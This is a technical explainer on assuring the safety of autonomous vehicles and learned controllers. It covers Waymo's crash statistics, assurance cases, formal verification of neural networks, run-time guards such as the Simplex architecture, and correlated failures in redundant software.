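The counts in the table are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The company starts with the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city.

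Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of crashes with reported injuries, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo's results look slightly worse than they are.

An earlier comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an even earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which crashes with a reported injury were 80% less common than for human drivers. That reduction is now 82%, so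 the advantage has lasted while the service has grown nearly fortyfold.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo cars. The company does not say how often its car was the one behind.

### Objections to the comparison

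Critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. According to Quartz, they also note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that severe crashes are few. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in a statement Waymo published in June 2026 that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

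The average human driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so car age explains little of the difference. No comparable study separates out sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

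The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Some Waymo cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the whole result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by a similar amount.

Waymo's record also only partly meets the conditions for a valid test. The miles are real driving, which is better than any simulation, but they represent future driving only if the service stays on similar roads. The software has changed many times, and Waymo combines all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The newest release could therefore be better or worse than the combined record. Crash counts omit some harms, such as a delayed ambulance, and dangerous acts that happened to end well, such as passing a school bus.

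### What so few serious crashes and deaths can show

The formula for failure-free operation helps interpret each city's results. The last column below gives the chance that average human drivers would have had so few serious crashes over the same distance.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Actual | Chance for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | Below 0.01% |
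| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | About 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence by itself. In Atlanta, human drivers would also have had no serious crashes about one time in seven. Across all five areas, Waymo's cars had three serious crashes when 58 were expected, which leaves little doubt that such crashes are rarer. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

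Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the national average would be just under 95%. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

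Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since similar crashes cause both. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal a rare fault that only software would have.

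Waymo's record is even further from showing that its cars meet the standard Bloomfield and Rushby thought the public might demand, which is 100 times fewer deaths than the national average. Showing that would take at least 27.5 billion miles, or more than 130 years at four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in mid-2026.

### Building an assurance case

Waymo does not use its crash record to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It bases that decision on what it calls a safety case, and treats the crash record as a later check on whether the process worked. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Engineers begin with the main claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. For a driverless taxi service, part of the case might look like this:

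| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **The taxis are safe enough to run in Phoenix for the next year** | The claims below, taken together |
| The safety requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis and reports of past incidents |
| The software meets its specification | Reviews, proofs and tests on new data |
| Dangerous failures are rare in real driving | Miles driven, combined with earlier confidence |
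| Next year's driving will resemble past driving | Comparison of roads, weather and traffic |
| The latest update has made nothing worse | Simulation and a limited release |

Each row supports the others. Miles driven are weak evidence if the roads are about to change, and a perfect match to the specification does not help if the requirements missed a hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses conservative Bayesian inference for the claim about rare failures, and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the road testing needed to a feasible amount. The argument should include the source of that confidence so that a reviewer can challenge it.

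The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows how such a case can change under review. In the early 1990s its builders wanted to claim that the software in its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Reviewers then looked at the whole plant and found that, because it also had a simpler protection system without software, it would be safe enough if the software failed at most once in 1,000 demands. Regulators accepted that figure, and later tests with realistic demands supported it with high confidence.

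An assurance case should also show how much doubt remains, because even a small doubt can raise the chance of failure far above the claimed rate. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but don't know how often it fails if they are wrong. At worst, it would fail every time. Allowing for that 1% doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand could be about 1 in 100, which is 1,000 times the claimed rate.

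A less extreme assumption than that worst case leads to the same problem. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers are 90% confident that a system fails once in 10 million missions, and think it would otherwise fail once in 100. The overall chance of failure per mission is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the engineers are wrong. Claiming a failure rate lower than one in 10 million would hardly change this.

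Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If engineers could show that the system would still fail at most once in 10,000 missions if the main claim were wrong, the overall chance of failure per mission would drop to about 1 in 100,000. Safe operation also reduces doubt about the main claim, so the safety case should change as experience accumulates. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for companies to keep updating the safety case with evidence from use.

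## Proving properties of neural networks

A proof about a neural network establishes that every input in one specified set, including inputs that were never tested, produces an output in another specified set. For example, engineers might prove that a network chooses "brake" whenever the gap is below 20 metres and the speed is above 15 metres per second. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed calculation, even though nobody wrote its rules. They can give a level of confidence that would take thousands of years to reach by testing alone, but only about properties that somebody has been able to write down.

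### A proof by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input, two units in the middle and one output. To give it a meaning, let the input x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the middle of its lane, with negative numbers for the left. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. Units of this kind are called ReLUs, for "rectified linear units", and are very common. With weights of 1 and −1, the network calculates:

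first unit = max(0, x)

second unit = max(0, −x)

output = first unit + second unit

If the car is 0.6 metres to the right, the units give 0.6 and 0. If it is 0.6 metres to the left, they give 0 and 0.6. Either way the output is 0.6, the car's distance from the middle.

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2 while the car is within 1 metre of the middle. They cannot try every value of x, but they can calculate the range of values each of the two units can take when x is between −1 and 1. Both must lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

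The output could reach 2 only if both units were 1, which would require the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once. The method includes this impossible case because it treats the units as independent, although both depend on the same x. Splitting the input into two halves removes the problem.

| Input x | First unit | Second unit | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
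| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Every x belongs to one of the halves, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property is true. Splitting at 0.5 instead would lower the bound only to 1.5, and the engineers would have to split again.

A loose bound can fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one if the arithmetic is right. Showing that a property is false requires a counterexample, an input that violates it.

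Splitting the inputs soon produces too many combinations to check. Cutting each of five inputs into 10 parts gives 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check. But a small colour picture has 3,072 brightness values, and cutting each into two parts gives a number of combinations with 925 digits. Engineers can instead split on whether each unit's value is above or below zero. Once that is settled for every unit, the network reduces to simple linear formulas. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, a 91-digit number, so a practical method has to avoid checking almost all of them.

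### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for neural networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on an aircraft's certified computers. They therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

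Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height determine which of the 45 networks to use.

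Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer in a situation between those tested. Proof was not yet an alternative, because the tools available then could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 units between input and output.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample to the property. It starts with the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one by one, and splits on a unit only if repeated repairs fail. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the bounds on every unit. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds were often tight enough that it didn't need to split on the rest. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

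Katz and colleagues tried ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
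| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| The aircraft are far apart in height | The advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |

The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property rather than in the networks.

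These proofs were feasible because the networks were small and, at least as importantly, because each input is a physical quantity. An engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles. A camera component takes in brightness values, and no range of those means "a stopped car", so nobody can write a full specification for it.

Even in this favourable case, the proofs could be wrong, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that the checks did not guarantee a correct result.

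### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

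The best tools still carry bounds through the network and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, but they use sloping lines where the hand calculation used fixed numbers. A bound such as "at most 0.5x + 0.5" captures how a unit depends on the input, so it rules out more impossible combinations of values. The tools also check many cases at once on graphics processors.

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three tools settled all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table also gives the winner's results on some of the other problems.

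| What the networks do | Adjustable values | Inputs | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sort photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sort larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
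| Sort photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem for the largest network, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on over a third of the problems for the two transformers, which are among the smallest networks in the table. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs, and it is harder to bound. The two in the table are cut-down versions with two or three layers. Language models have many billions of adjustable values, far more than any network in the competition.

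The people who propose problems often remove the easy ones, so the 94% does not estimate how often a proof would succeed in practice. For one set, a researcher first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it ran out of time on 5%. He then chose many of the hard ones for the competition, where the tool settled 38 of 60.

Most of the image problems are about whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer, but the properties checked for other networks can have more practical meaning. Engineers at Collins Aerospace asked whether the predicted lifetime of the aircraft parts stays within an expected range for given sensor readings, and whether it consistently rises or consistently falls as the readings increase. Other problems concern networks that steer a simulated drone or predict the flow of power in an electricity grid.

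Verification tools can themselves have bugs. The competition's organisers penalise a tool that reports that a property holds when another tool has a valid counterexample, or that produces an invalid counterexample. They penalised the winner once and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it in two months.

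This check works only when some tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT, which received ten penalties on other problems, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But the people who set the transformer problems had removed most cases with a counterexample, so the contest would probably not have caught a false proof there. To remedy this, Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having each tool output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

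Rounding also remains a problem because many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds numbers. When a network is close to violating a property, the tool's result can differ from what happens on the computer, and whether the property holds may even depend on which software runs the network. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property than the one they need.

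### Stable answers and right answers

For images, engineers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same as long as no brightness value in a particular image changes by more than a stated amount. The answer can still be wrong, for example if the network misses a stopped car in every version of the image.

Researchers can connect robustness to correctness by starting from images that people have labelled. One network in the competition correctly classifies 83.5% of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every brightness value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were only 57% and 35%. Training for robustness to larger changes reduced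 the network's accuracy, and a vision system that misclassified about four images in ten would be of little use in a car, even if its answers were stable.

These proofs also cover only a tiny neighbourhood of each labelled photograph. The next image from a car's camera will not be within 2 steps of any of them. Shifting a vehicle sideways by one pixel can change the values along its edges by much more than that. An engineer could rerun the proof on the new image, but without a label, the result would show only that the network's answer was stable.

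Some researchers have replaced arbitrary changes in brightness with changes that have a physical cause. One set of problems in the competition concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves or turns slightly. In 93 of 100 cases, the winning tool proved that the robot would still recognise the object, and in six it found counterexamples. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, so proving even this more meaningful property gives little assurance about a robot that drives around a room.

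Robustness is still worth checking, because a failed check can reveal a weakness that test accuracy doesn't show. The traffic-sign networks in the table identified up to 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool could prove any of the 45 robustness properties for them, and α,β-CROWN found small changes to the image that altered the answer in 36 cases.

### Proofs about a whole control loop

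The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They do not establish that two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network advises next. Proving that requires following the aircraft and the network together through time. Engineers start with all the positions and speeds the aircraft might have, bound the network's output for them, and use the laws of motion to calculate every position and speed that could follow. They repeat this for each time step and check that none of the results is a collision. Sasaki describes a separate competition for such problems as complementary to VNN-COMP.

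Loose bounds are a bigger problem in a control loop because each step starts from the result of the last one. In the earlier example, the car is within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. If its controller halves that distance every second, the car is within 0.5 metres after one second and 0.25 metres after two. But plain intervals treat the position and the correction as independent. They add a correction of up to 0.5 metres in either direction to a position up to 1 metre from the middle, which gives a bound of 1.5 metres after one second and 2.25 metres after two. Tools for control loops therefore have to track how the correction depends on the position.

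A camera makes the loop much harder to analyse, because the proof must then cover the images the camera could produce at each position. Researchers have addressed this by training a second network, called a generator, to produce those images. In one set of competition problems, the system steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing everything else that might vary in the scene, and produces the image the camera would capture. The steering network then responds to that image.

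The two networks have only four inputs when joined, so the problem again resembles ACAS Xu. The researchers wanted to replace the joined network with simple linear formulas, which are easier to follow through time, and had to prove that the formulas' error never exceeded a stated amount. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

Another set of cases is closer to the task of one car following another. One network, the generator, draws a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the drawing. The tools check whether the estimate always stays close to the given distance. The two best tools proved that it does in 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unsettled.

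Such proofs assume that the generator can produce every image that matters. If it learned only from photographs of a dry taxiway, the proof does not cover snowy conditions. Two numbers that vary within fixed limits also cannot represent everything that might appear in front of an aircraft, such as a fuel truck. The generator is itself a learned component, so engineers would need testing to show that its images match reality.

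In the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 54% of the assumptions were about the mathematical model and only 8.5% were about sensing and perception. Many of the safety guarantees held only if the system started within a stated range of conditions. For example, a guarantee for a car that starts in the middle of its lane may not apply to one that has already drifted.

### Combining proof with testing

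If engineers cannot prove a property of the camera software, they may still be able to prove properties of the parts around it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such proofs with simulated tests and stated assumptions. Its main example is a car with automatic emergency braking, which must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead.

The car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and acts on the middle of the three values. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but nobody guarantees anything about the camera system.

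When both guarantees apply, the middle value always lies between the two accurate readings, so the camera cannot make it inaccurate. Suppose the true distance is 80 metres, the radar measures 79 and the laser 81. The middle value is 81 if the camera reports 200, and 79 if it reports 10. Vin and colleagues proved this property in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short.

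Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations. ScenicProver counts these as safe without running them and uses all its computing time on the other 65%. It then adds the possible failure rates, so if the measurement could be wrong in 4% of cases and the brakes too weak in 1%, the car fails in at most 5%, even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together.

| | Emergency braking | Drone flying along a wall |
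|---|---|---|
| Situations covered by proof and assumptions | 35% | 53% |
| Success rate shown by testing the whole system for 8 hours | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Success rate shown by ScenicProver in the same time | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The success rates are lower limits, so the real rates may be higher. For the braking system, ScenicProver showed more in 15 minutes than testing the whole system did in eight hours. It also keeps the evidence for each part separate, so if an update changes only the camera software, engineers can keep the controller proof and repeat only the tests that involve the camera.

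Some of this gain depends on trusting the manufacturers, because ScenicProver does not check for sensor failures in the conditions where the manufacturers promise accuracy. Vin and colleagues also assumed that the brakes work well enough at least 99% of the time. ScenicProver lists such assumptions next to the proofs and tests that support the final claim, so a reviewer can see what to question.

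Writing the proofs takes skilled work. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, while Claude Code wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. They did not have to trust Claude Code, because ScenicProver produces the statements to be proved and Lean rejects any invalid proof.

The results are still far from the targets for a safety-critical device. A success rate of 94.59% allows for one failure in about 18 encounters, and the drone's 99.81% for one in about 530. Both figures apply only to the simulation. The simulated camera was also much easier to handle than a real one, because it only added a small random error to the true distance and never missed a car. ScenicProver can test real camera software instead, but the result would depend on whether the simulated images led the software to make the same mistakes it makes on the road.

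## Guarding a learned component while it runs

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned component is safe on every possible input can still check what it does with each input it receives. A run-time guard is a separate, usually simpler part that makes this check, and overrides the component or stops the system if the system risks breaching a safety limit. The guard only has to detect when the system is close to a state from which it could not recover; it does not have to work out the best action. Adelard notes that if ordinary software could do that, engineers would use it instead of the learned component.

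The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully vouch for, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Zheng and colleagues point out that the backup can be much less capable than the main controller. In a car, for example, a backup that can only stop the vehicle is enough if stopping is safe.

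The idea is older than its use with machine learning. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. Some designs don't need a verified backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that store the last safe path they calculated and can return to it at any time.

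### One cycle on a small rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a rover that drives itself along a laboratory corridor. A neural network steers it, and a guard runs on the same computer in a separate compartment, which protects it from crashes and cyberattacks on the network's side. Each cycle takes a tenth of a second:

1. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scans the corridor. Ordinary software reduces up to 300,000 points to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side.
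2. The network receives these distances and proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
3. The guard compares the distances with three safety zones. If nothing is inside them, it passes the proposal on unchanged. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and at 1 in the middle zone.
4. If something is in the innermost zone, the guard stops the rover, and a person must confirm before the network can drive again.

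The guard has to act early enough for the backup to work. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with cycle time t and braking deceleration b, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2b) to stop. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover travels 30 centimetres in one cycle before it begins to brake. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the floor was slippery.

They then drove the rover at a wall at nearly top speed, and it slowed in stages and stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard triggered a stop within one cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The guard limited the speed where the walls were close, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

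These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't give a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues also kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a two-metre-wide corridor. They justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, but that limit no longer held during the simulated attack.

The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. In a second experiment, a network balanced a pendulum upright while the guard calculated an index of instability. The index was 0 when the pendulum was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could reliably recover. The backup took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. Strictly, the guard should have predicted the index one step ahead, since a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond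 recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, and never saw a command push the pendulum that far.

### Guards on fighter jets

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on a modified F-16 fighter. The guard enforced an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load on the pilot of 0.2 to 4 g.

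To enforce the altitude limits and the boundary, this guard blends two commands instead of switching between them. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. Let h be the smallest safety margin anywhere on that path. The aircraft then receives:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how late and how sharply the guard takes over.

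In five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits. The guard passed all 14 tests, although the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the guard's model predicts. The guard also began to act rather far from the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

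With 95% confidence, fourteen successes in the flight tests rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5. The guard was also supervising a human pilot in those tests, not a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related guard on a neural network that flew the same type of aircraft, but only in simulation. The flight tests are still relevant to learned controllers because the guard does the same calculation whether a pilot or a network proposes the command, though a network might fly the aircraft in ways the pilot did not try.

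The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which pulls the aircraft up at the last instant if it is about to hit the ground, has a longer record. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, it relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. It therefore doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image.

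### Guarding the component or improving it

In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe two opposing views of how to make a system with a learned component safe. The dependability perspective, as they call it, places little or no trust in the component and relies on guards. The trustworthiness perspective seeks assurance of the component itself through careful training, testing and examination. In their position paper that October, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they argued firmly for guards. They urged engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", and asked governments to encourage or require external monitoring in high-risk uses.

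Advocates of runtime guards argue that engineers can understand a small guard completely, while testing alone cannot make up for how little they understand a large neural network. Engineers have long guarded bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way. Guards may also make updates easier. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an industry standard for unmanned aircraft whose backers hope it will let developers change a guarded component without having the whole vehicle recertified.

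The case for improving the component itself is that a guard prevents only the hazards that its designers specified and that it can detect. An emergency brake helps with forward collisions, but these are only part of the 37 categories into which an American study sorted 5.9 million crashes. A guard also can't make a poor component useful. If the component makes a dangerous proposal every few minutes, the system will be safe but will keep stopping. Better training reduces the number of such proposals, and the proofs and tests described earlier can expose weaknesses before anyone is at risk. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but deny that it amounts to assurance, partly because much of it aims at stable answers, when safety needs accurate ones.

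Many options lie between the two positions, because engineers can give a component some credit without relying on it completely. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs very strong assurance. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

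A car could have similar layers. Suppose its main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and brake hard. A learned safety system between the two could detect the obstacle earlier and change lanes in case it was dangerous. This middle system would only have to reduce the number of emergency stops, a claim modest enough for engineers to test.

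Engineers on both sides might therefore build similar cars and disagree mainly about what they could claim for them. The argument for guards is very strong for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, since satellite navigation and simple software can enforce the boundary whatever the learned component does. The argument is much weaker for a car in a city, where the guard has to locate pedestrians.

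### When the guard must also perceive

A guard that uses the main system's model of the road inherits any errors in that model. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several proposed guards for this, including one based on the RSS following-distance rules.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians. On ordinary roads, the guard needs a second view of the world, from its own sensors or from different software that interprets the same sensors. This view can be simpler than the main system's, which has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians to predict where each will go. The guard could treat both as obstacles and keep a wide space around them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a simpler view to be more reliable but say this is hard to demonstrate.

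In Cofer's example, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using camera images. The guard estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network, from GPS, conventional software that detects the painted line, and sensors that measure acceleration. It uses whichever estimate currently has the smallest likely error. To provoke mistakes, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The guard works because a runway, unlike a pedestrian, has a known position and a painted line.

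Extra sensors also help only if the car combines their results well. On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
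| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Because of these changes, the software never worked out her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say carmakers now use better methods of combining sensor data, but nobody knows how to assure these methods. They suggest that the car use its current model of the road to predict what its sensors should detect next. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappeared from the images, the car would treat this as a surprise and might infer that something unseen was hiding it. This could catch some errors that a frame-by-frame system misses, but they offer it as a direction for research.

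### Why independence matters

Suppose two perception channels each miss 1 dangerous obstacle in 1,000, and the car is in danger only if both miss the same one. The chance of that is:

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses when the first has missed

If the channels fail independently, the last term is 1 in 1,000, and both miss 1 obstacle in a million. If they share a tenth of their misses, the term is 1 in 10, and both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000.

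| Share of misses in common | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

At 10%, the pair is still ten times better than one channel, but 100 times worse than an engineer who assumed independence would expect. Improving one channel may not help. If developers corrected every miss that channel did not share with the other, the pair would still miss about 1 obstacle in 10,000. A guard with no faults would have no misses to share, but nobody can expect a learned guard to be faultless.

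John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence for ordinary software in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program to decide whether to launch a simulated missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random test cases and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

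Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different AI models and programming languages did not prevent this. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

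Redundancy still helped. On average, single programs failed on 387 cases, and groups of three that voted failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one.

How effective voting appears depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the improvement from a vote as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. A rough calculation from Ron and colleagues' averages gives about two-thirds. However, the remaining failures, which are the ones that matter for safety, are still hundreds of times more numerous than independence predicts.

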